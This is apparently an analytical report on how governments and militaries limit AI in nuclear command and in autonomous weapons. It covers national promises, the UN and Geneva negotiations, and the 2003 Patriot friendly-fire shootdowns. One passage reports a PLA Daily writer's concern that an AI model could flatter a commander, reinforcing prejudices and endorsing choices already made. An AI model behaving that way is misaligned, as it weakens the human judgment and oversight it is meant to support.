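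The closest thing to an American ban is in the framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security, which President Biden issued in October 2024. The framework listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, including removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The 2022 review had already said the United States would keep a human in the loop for these actions, and the framework prohibited agencies from doing otherwise.

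### What the June 2026 rescission removed

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which included the framework and its nuclear clause. None of the remaining American promises is worded as a prohibition, so an official who wants to automate part of nuclear warning no longer has to explain why the project falls outside a list of banned uses. The Senate's draft defence bill would write a new prohibition into law, but only on using AI to decide on a launch.

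The rescission left the other commitments in place. The president cannot repeal section 1638 by memorandum, and the memorandum did not mention the 2022 joint paper or the understanding with Xi. A month earlier, in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration had itself promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association still listed that as American policy in July.

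The new wording leaves out the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". One could read this as stricter, because the promise no longer applies only to critical actions, or as looser, because one person somewhere in the chain might now be enough. The 2022 text required a person at each critical action. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence, but they cut the phrase that required officials to consider each step separately.

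The June memorandum has no nuclear clause, but its definition of the chain of command may help. It describes the chain as a designated succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, and it commits the government to safeguarding that chain. On a natural reading, software cannot be part of it. That would protect the launch decision but do little for the warning that precedes it, since an analyst's report is not an order. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days. Outsiders would not know if the annex restored the nuclear clause or loosened it further.

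In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in the memorandum's policy for national security agencies, although he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The policy on nuclear launch does seem to have continued, but a binding instruction under it has been lost. That instruction would have mattered most in routine decisions about what software to buy and connect.

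### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

China's statements have addressed only human control over the decision and the weapon. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government wrote that ultimate responsibility must rest with humans, who must also control all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording covers a weapon that acts without orders, but not software that gives a leader bad advice, because such software takes no unauthorised action.

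Russia prefers to set its own rules. In its comments on a UN resolution on military AI adopted in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. In its national report to the 2026 review conference, Russia states that people's involvement and judgment are decisive "in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the top military and political leadership. Russia presents this as its existing practice and does not specify which steps people must carry out. The phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough that Russia could read it to include warning.

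India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, promised at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as did France, Britain and the United States. The document repeats the "informing and executing" language of the 2022 paper, so Pakistan has in effect accepted a wider promise than India or China.

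The table compares the main texts. "Yes" means that the wording covers the step, and "unclear" means that one could argue either way.

| Promise | Warning and advice | Decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| France, Britain and the US, August 2022 | Yes, if critical | Yes | Yes, if critical |
| US posture review, October 2022 | Yes, if critical | Yes | Yes, if critical |
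| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US section 1638 | No | Implied | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | No | Implied | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | No | Yes | Unclear |
| US national report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

France's 2026 report to the review conference simply recalled the 2022 commitment. The three national reports show that governments were willing to repeat the principle that year, but separately and in their own words. After the conference, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers, including the United States and China, on how to put the principle into practice. On that evidence, the understanding between Biden and Xi had produced no follow-up by mid-2026.

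### The UN vote

Six states without nuclear weapons, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, sought something more definite. They proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the UN General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The demand covers the whole chain, from sensors to crews, and is not limited to what is "critical".

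The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to explain, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they put this into practice. Its stated concerns include less time for decisions, malfunction, intrusion and "hallucinations" (false outputs that an AI system presents as fact). Despite the word "demands", the resolution has no legal force.

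According to the United Nations record, 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The nine included France, Russia, Britain, the United States, Israel and North Korea. China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, call it unsurprising that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. Still, it is a little surprising that three of the opponents had made the promises closest to the text. The resolution takes note of two of those promises, the French and British policy of human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions.

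The American government's reasons for its nuclear vote are clearest from its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general. According to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, under Biden. Klare sees the nuclear vote as part of the same outlook. That seems plausible, but it can't explain the French and British votes on the nuclear resolution, since neither country opposed the companion one.

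The resolution's wording suggests other reasons. A government that has promised human involvement in critical actions may not want to promise it for every component of a large, partly automated system. The resolution also opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use, which states relying on nuclear deterrence are reluctant to endorse. And it does not define "control and oversight", an omission Russia had objected to in other texts.

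Votes against the resolution were not votes for machine launch, but they showed that the nuclear powers want to promise human control on their own terms, without outsiders deciding what it requires. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

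### What Strategic Command wants AI for

The officers who run American nuclear forces have been fairly open about wanting AI in the earlier steps. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told a military intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command, but that the military must never allow it to make those decisions. Correll took the same position in 2026, saying that AI would help humans make key decisions but not replace them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

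Correll's plans are mostly about warning and intelligence. He wants tools that spot patterns leaders may have missed, and he wants the military to combine data from space-based sensors with other intelligence to detect threats better. He thinks AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would. He also complained that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, partly because agencies and commands don't share their intelligence data. In his written answers to the Senate, he had already promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to keep the nuclear command network working.

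The promise and the plans are consistent, since a commander can sincerely refuse to let software launch missiles and still want it to watch for them. But the plans could still let AI influence the "key" decisions covered by the promise, because they concern the information that shapes those decisions. The tools are meant to spot patterns that people miss, and the more useful they are in this way, the harder their output may be for an analyst to confirm independently.

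Analysts can often verify findings they would never have made themselves, for example by looking again at the images the software picked out. Verification takes time, and early signs of a crisis leave much more time for it than a missile already in flight does. Correll's goal of getting warning signs earlier is therefore easier to reconcile with human control than using AI to classify an incoming attack. The public statements don't distinguish between the two uses.

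### What a promise about the last step gives up

Suppose one program classifies five heat signals as missiles heading for American silos. A second program combines the signals with intelligence reports and rates an attack 97% likely. A third drafts three responses. An officer reads the assessment to the president, who chooses one of the responses, and crews launch.

Nobody has broken the promise in the wording that Biden and Xi agreed, because a human made the decision. Section 1638 is also satisfied, because people carried out the order. Whether the 2022 wording is satisfied depends on what the officer did. If the officer could see the underlying data, had time to doubt the programs and could tell the president about those doubts, a human helped inform the decision. If the officer only read out what was on the screen, a human was present but the programs supplied the information. Nobody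 has said publicly which of these would count as being "in the loop".

A promise that covers only the launch decision still rules out a system that launches on its own when its sensors register an attack or when the leadership stops answering. The United States has little need for such a system because it can rely on submarines that an enemy would find hard to destroy. A state that fears losing its leaders and most of its weapons in a surprise attack would sacrifice more by keeping the promise, because it would give up a way to guarantee a response. North Korea, which has good reason to fear such an attack, is one of the two nuclear powers that have made no promise.

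There is a reasonable argument for allowing AI in the earlier steps. A ban on AI in early warning would also ban software that catches faulty sensors and rules out false tracks, and a false alarm may be the most likely way for a nuclear war to start by accident. Older equipment is not necessarily safe. Agahi concludes that AI's effect on nuclear security will depend on how reliable it is and whether the safeguards keep it supporting human judgment instead of replacing it.

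Reliability is hard to establish, however. Engineers can train software on the thousands of past missile tests and satellite launches, but nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. They have to simulate one, and a real enemy would try to make the attack look different from the simulation. A program may therefore be very good at recognising ordinary launches but untested on the attack it is meant to detect. This is a reason to use AI first where its mistakes are easy to see, such as monitoring the health of sensors, and last where it would declare that an attack is in progress.

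The wider promises could cover this if governments spelled them out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for "cooperative security agreements" that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to run new fail-safe reviews, which would look for ways its systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A government could run such a review in secret and without trusting its rivals, so this may be the easier proposal to carry out.

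An operational safeguard might, for example, require at least two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone briefs the president. It might require that officers can see what the software has discarded, or that the president hears the human analysts' level of confidence as well as the software's confidence estimate. Rules like these would give "informing" a meaning that an inspector could test. A rival still couldn't easily verify compliance, because it can't examine the software in a command post from space the way it can count missile silos.

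None of the promises restricts AI in conventional forces, even where it could cause a nuclear crisis. An AI-assisted targeting system might fail to detect that the enemy also uses a radar or communications site for nuclear warning, and recommend striking it. If the strike went ahead, the enemy's leaders might believe that a nuclear attack was about to begin. This could happen even if both sides kept their promises and left humans in full control of their nuclear weapons.

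## What limits have other armed forces adopted, alone and together?

Governments have promised less about conventional weapons than about nuclear launch, and their promises are harder to compare because nearly every government defines "fully autonomous" differently. Israel's Harpy, the radar-hunting drone that would need both of the Pentagon's senior reviews, makes the differences easier to see. Several other countries have adopted texts that sound stricter than the Pentagon's, but most of those texts would allow the Harpy.

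### Britain, France, Japan and NATO

Britain set its current standard in June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside its AI strategy. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean a person supervising in real time or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. A commander who chose the Harpy's search area and flight time would seem to have set such limits. Like the American standard, the British one requires someone to have thought about the attack but not to have picked the target.

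In November 2024 the ministry turned this policy into internal rules with Joint Service Publication 936, whose directions defence staff must follow. Each major defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The rules cover military AI in general, including tools that sort intelligence, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But they are not law, and the ministry can rewrite them without asking Parliament.

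France's most developed text is an advisory opinion on lethal autonomous weapons, published in April 2021 by the defence minister's ethics committee, a standing panel of officers and civilians. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own rules of operation beyond the framework its commanders set, and could decide to act without any human assessing the situation. The committee urged France to renounce such weapons, because they would break the chain of command and nobody could guarantee that they would comply with the law of war. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, subject to conditions such as trained users and a legal review. It defined these as weapons that carry out tasks a commander has assigned for a set time, place and set of conditions. Those tasks may include identifying and engaging targets.

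The Harpy falls on the permitted side of that line, and so does much of what the Pentagon calls autonomous. The French refusal is firmer than anything in the American directive, but it concerns machines that rewrite their own orders, which few commanders would want. French diplomats have taken the distinction to the United Nations talks in Geneva. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists a 2022 paper by France, Germany and five other European states. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a campaigners' bulletin on the talks, the seven states proposed to outlaw lethal systems "operating completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest.

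Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for the research and development of equipment that uses AI. Staff first sort projects by risk, based mainly on how much the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. The ministry will not develop a lethal weapon that works with no human involvement at all. Unlike the Pentagon's senior reviews, the guidelines apply while engineers are still experimenting, but they do not cover the decision to put a weapon into service and use it, where the American directive is strictest.

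In October 2021, the NATO allies agreed on six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are close to the Pentagon's five principles of 2020, with lawfulness added. The alliance kept all six when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The principles are a political promise among allies, and each government carries them out through its own rules. None of them requires a person to approve an attack. On responsibility, the allies promised "appropriate levels of judgment and care", wording that American diplomats later adapted in Geneva.

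### China

The fullest Chinese text is a diplomatic paper, so it does not order the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to do anything. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which its delegation submitted in Geneva, the government proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

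1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, calls this a remarkably narrow line that excludes many of the capabilities China is developing. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate effect, makes the ban nearly redundant because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Armed forces would also have no good reason to buy a weapon that nobody can stop, that attacks anything and that keeps changing. The ban would not cover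 the Harpy, which attacks only radars and does not learn.

Chinese diplomats wrote that acceptable weapons are "always under human control" and that people can suspend them at any time. A drone that hunts radars without a data link fails that condition, although it is far from having all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Many existing missiles are in the same position. If China took its definition of "acceptable" seriously, its policy would be stricter than the American directive, but the diplomats' paper leaves countries to decide their own measures "based on their own national situation". It also urges countries to "enhance self-restraint" in research and development, without specifying what they should refrain from.

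At home, the Chinese military more often makes a narrower point, that AI must not replace human decisions in battle. Its official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, argued this in January 2025, adding that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on operators for the final decision, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another article from the same month, notes that editors review the newspaper's contents for alignment with military and party positions. The articles are therefore good evidence of the official position, but they are not binding.

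*PLA Daily* writers have warned about unreliable data, malfunctions, loss of human control and unintended escalation. One article, which the South China Morning Post reported on, discussed sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The writer feared that a model could reinforce a commander's prejudices, ignore alternatives and endorse a choice the commander had already made. That would undermine human control even if the commander still made every decision.

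An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for claims that a human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI. It found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of that rise reflects the growth of AI coverage, from 967 articles to 2,513. As a share of that coverage, the claim rose only from about 5% to 6%, but enthusiasm for AI has not displaced it. The *PLA Daily* writers defend a commander's authority over the operation, which a commander can keep while using munitions that find their own targets.

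The Chinese government also promised, in a November 2025 white paper on its foreign ministry's website, that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it said it was advancing "military intelligence", meaning AI-enabled forces, in line with global military trends and its own needs. Outsiders have little way to check what that involves. China is legally obliged to review new weapons, but the Lieber Institute found that it discloses very little about those reviews.

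### Russia

Russia accepts that a person must answer for the use of lethal force but rejects nearly every proposal to define how. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), it holds that each state should decide the "forms and methods" of human control for itself. Its officials consider existing law sufficient for any autonomous weapon that may appear. Since 2022, its armed forces have had internal guidelines on developing and using weapons that use AI.

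Russian diplomats have listed ways to exercise responsibility, such as limits on target types, area, time and scale, along with realistic testing, trained operators and a means of switching the weapon off. Several of these are also in Directive 3000.09, but Russia offers them as options, so it would break no rule by leaving one out.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine exposes a weakness in every text that relies on human control. Such control prevents a machine from choosing the wrong target by itself, but it doesn't help when the operator means to hit civilians. Russian forces fly some small attack drones on fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot cut off. The operator sees the target and can abort at any time, so these drones are under about as much human control as a weapon can be. The Lieber Institute reports that Russian forces have used them to attack civilians deliberately. It puts civilian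 casualties from short-range drones in 2025 at 577 killed and 3,288 injured, 120% more than in 2024.

| Text | Who issued it | Force | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Ministry of Defence | Policy, then binding internal rules | Weapons that attack without "context-appropriate" human involvement |
| French opinion (2021) | Ethics committee advising the minister | Advice | Weapons that can change their own rules of operation and act without human assessment |
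| NATO principles (2021) | Allied governments | Political promise | Unlawful or ungovernable AI, but no class of weapon |
| Japanese guidelines (2025) | Defence ministry | Internal guidance on research and development | Lethal weapons with no human involvement |
| Chinese paper (2022) | Delegation in Geneva | Diplomatic proposal | Weapons with all five characteristics |
| Russian concept (2022) | Defence establishment | Internal guidelines | Removing human responsibility, with the method left open |

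### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Endorsing states promise measures such as legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

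More states endorsed the revised text, which committed them to less. The February version called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version kept "appropriate care" but omitted the reference to human judgment, along with a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States had thus removed the central phrase of its own directive from its main international commitment on military AI, probably to make the text easier to endorse.

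Nobody enforces the declaration, so a government that loses interest can ignore it without withdrawing. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 to discuss implementing it. Since then its sponsor has turned against joint texts of this kind, voting against a general UN resolution on military AI in 2025 and declining to sign a summit declaration in 2026. The other 57 states remain formally committed, but the sponsor is no longer a reliable advocate for the declaration.

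That summit was the third in a series on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a modest "call to action" that invited governments to write national frameworks. Israel attended but did not sign, and the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, again including the United States, endorsed a more concrete "Blueprint for Action". China sent a delegation but declined to endorse it.

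In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed an undemanding text that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged states to share information about their oversight where national security allowed. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that China, Israel, Russia, the United States and other regional military powers refused. China had already declined to sign in Seoul, but the American refusal was new, and it left the signatories without either of the two largest military powers.

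### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. The parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto. The treaty's group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which confirm that the law of war applies and that people remain responsible.

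Since 2024 the experts have been drafting possible elements of an agreement. Their December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This description would cover the Harpy, as the American definition does, and it does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or unstoppable, so it is much wider than the Chinese list or the French idea of full autonomy.

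The American delegation has objected mainly to the words "human control". In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over a weapon's whole life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The Americans rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that a fixed standard would handicap their forces against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders remain accountable in any case.

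The American case has some merit, because a defence against drones may have only seconds to react, and a standard strict enough for a munition over a city could make that defence useless. But "context-appropriate" already allows for the difference, much as "appropriate" does in the Pentagon's own directive. The proposed replacement is also weaker than the directive, whose standard applies to a weapon's design, which a tester can examine. Good faith depends on the operator's state of mind, so an operator who honestly trusts software he cannot check is still acting in good faith.

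According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chairman told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen announced that 128 states had agreed on a text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But according to a summary on the Lieber Institute's site, the report does little more than reiterate existing law.

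Support for going further kept growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, up from the 42 that made the joint statement of September 2025. In November 2025, 156 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the experts to finish. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 states supported a further resolution a year later. By then Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had drafted a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

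The treaty's review conference took up that mandate in Geneva from November 16, 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the last night. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

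Løvold favours a treaty, but other accounts support his main points. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward.

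The Swiss have a point, because the new mandate goes further than the previous one. In 2023 the parties told the experts to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature. Now the experts must produce the instrument itself, but any party can still block the result or insist that it be voluntary. Until at least 2028, armed forces will have no international rules written specifically for autonomous weapons, only the general law of war and whatever limits they set themselves.

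### Has the wording loosened?

Britain's older policy on autonomous weapons restricted its armed forces less than it appeared to. In doctrine on uncrewed aircraft from September 2017, the Ministry of Defence promised that British weapons would always be under human control and that Britain had "no intention of developing" fully autonomous ones. But it defined an autonomous system as one that can understand a commander's higher intent and choose its own course of action. No machine of the time could do that, so the promise didn't rule out anything the ministry could have bought. A House of Lords committee complained in April 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

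The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile, in service since 2005, could search for armoured vehicles by radar after launch, within an area the crew had set. The general promise of human control allowed this radar version. The air force later added laser guidance because the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required crews to pick out each target.

The British government's 2017 promise used the words "control" and "always". By 2022 it had replaced them with "involvement" and "context-appropriate", and by 2024 the internal standard was "appropriate human oversight". Each later wording gives commanders more room than the 2017 promise did. But the 2022 wording applies to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, including existing ones. Ministers also kept repeating the old pledge against fully autonomous weapons. In 2024 the government declined another Lords committee's request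 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, so it is unclear exactly what the pledge covers.

China's wording has changed in a different way. In December 2016, it supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons and stressed human involvement in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, it still endorsed a binding instrument in 2018 but put forward the five characteristics. By 2022 it wrote that the international community "could consider" a ban on weapons that had all five. In October 2025 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature", which according to the Lieber Institute means after states have agreed on definitions and scope.

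Chinese diplomats have consistently insisted on human control, and their language on it is now firmer than Britain's. But they have become less willing to be bound to it by a treaty. China's own narrow definition is one of the things keeping states from agreeing, so China can indefinitely postpone the negotiations it supports.

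## Why would a commander want limits on AI?

The Geneva talks will not produce a binding rule before 2028, so for now armed forces will keep only the limits their own people want. Commanders want some limits because they need weapons that follow orders and don't hit their own troops. They also have to answer for what those weapons do, and many think deciding whether to kill is part of a soldier's job, even if software could do it faster. These motives don't all support the same limits. A commander who worries only about accuracy should drop a limit once the software is accurate enough, while one who worries about responsibility might keep it for good.

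### Confidence before use

Admiral Bradley's remarks in May 2026 were mostly about weapons behaving as ordered. At a panel discussion in Tampa, White and Schogol report, the moderator asked him about using AI to find targets and called it a "holy grail". Bradley replied that the first person to throw a stone from a sling also had to be confident that it would hit what he was aiming at. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* quotes a fuller version, in which he went on through bows, machine guns and cruise missiles to drones that use AI to aim. He expected the way his troops use these tools to change no more than it had at each earlier step.

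According to AP, he can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided people first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". He said very few weapons in use today, "if any", run real AI on board, but his command believes it can be done. He also promised that there would always be a human in the loop, and said his command does not let computers order or carry out lethal action. These statements are consistent if AI picks the targets and a person approves each strike. If he expects software to pick targets and strike without approval one day, they conflict, and the real limit is his condition that people first have confidence in the AI.

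If commanders limit AI because they want predictable weapons, their limits should tighten after a surprise and relax as test results improve. Bradley's command tests its AI tools before deploying them, which is consistent with this explanation. Keeping a limit after years of good results, or dropping one without any, would count against it. But good results may never be quite enough, because Bradley said no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", a rare event that nobody foresaw.

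Commanders can also be overconfident. In 2003 the US Army trusted a highly automated weapon that it had once told crews not to run in automatic mode.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, tells the system's history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

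Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer helps the crew, but nothing fires until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in a more cluttered sky where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies supported the view that Patriot's automatic logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

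That guidance was a self-imposed limit, and it lasted until the first war in which automatic mode was useful. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which came in too fast for people to manage each engagement by hand, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no accident, and the Army was very pleased with the system. Hawley summarised the research on people and automation in a 1992 paper and argued for caution, without success. Over the next decade the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training.

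The first shootdown came shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, in the opening days of the invasion of Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British account. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They interrogated the aircraft's transponder, which should automatically identify a friendly aircraft, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen.

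The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and only one was a fault in the aircraft. The transponder had failed, most likely because of a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The other factors included these:

- Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. They covered types from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.
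- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the airspace around them.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

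The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew checked and chose to fire, so there was a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. But everything they could see came from the same mistaken classification, and the Army had taught them to believe it.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On April 2 this precaution failed, and a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier.

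Accounts of how it happened differ. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that they were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18. Central Command, which ran the war, published its own summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, their matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

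The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's explains more, since Central Command's summary did not say why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. But he was writing 14 years later and from a personal point of view. In both accounts, several people stood between the radar and the launch, and none of them could independently check whether the threat was real.

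### What the inquiries blamed, and what changed

Central Command blamed the Tornado's loss on the failed transponder. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and that nobody had been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) examined both shootdowns and Patriot's overall performance. It blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems, and Patriot's "largely automatic" operation, with operators "trained to trust the system's software".

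The board thought that design made sense against heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were few missiles to shoot at. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, even though it wrongly engaged only about one in 20,000 friendly flights. The share of Patriot's targets that were hostile depended on how much friendly traffic there was, and the crews' training did not take this into account.

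The quickest change came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field and barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot crews did not fire again in that war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. This is strong evidence that commanders restrict automation to protect their own side, since they did so twice within weeks, when no treaty required it and no campaigner had asked for it. The Air Force also imposed the lasting restriction on an Army weapon, which matters because pilots bore the risk of a wrong shot, while troops on the ground would have borne the risk of a missile that got through.

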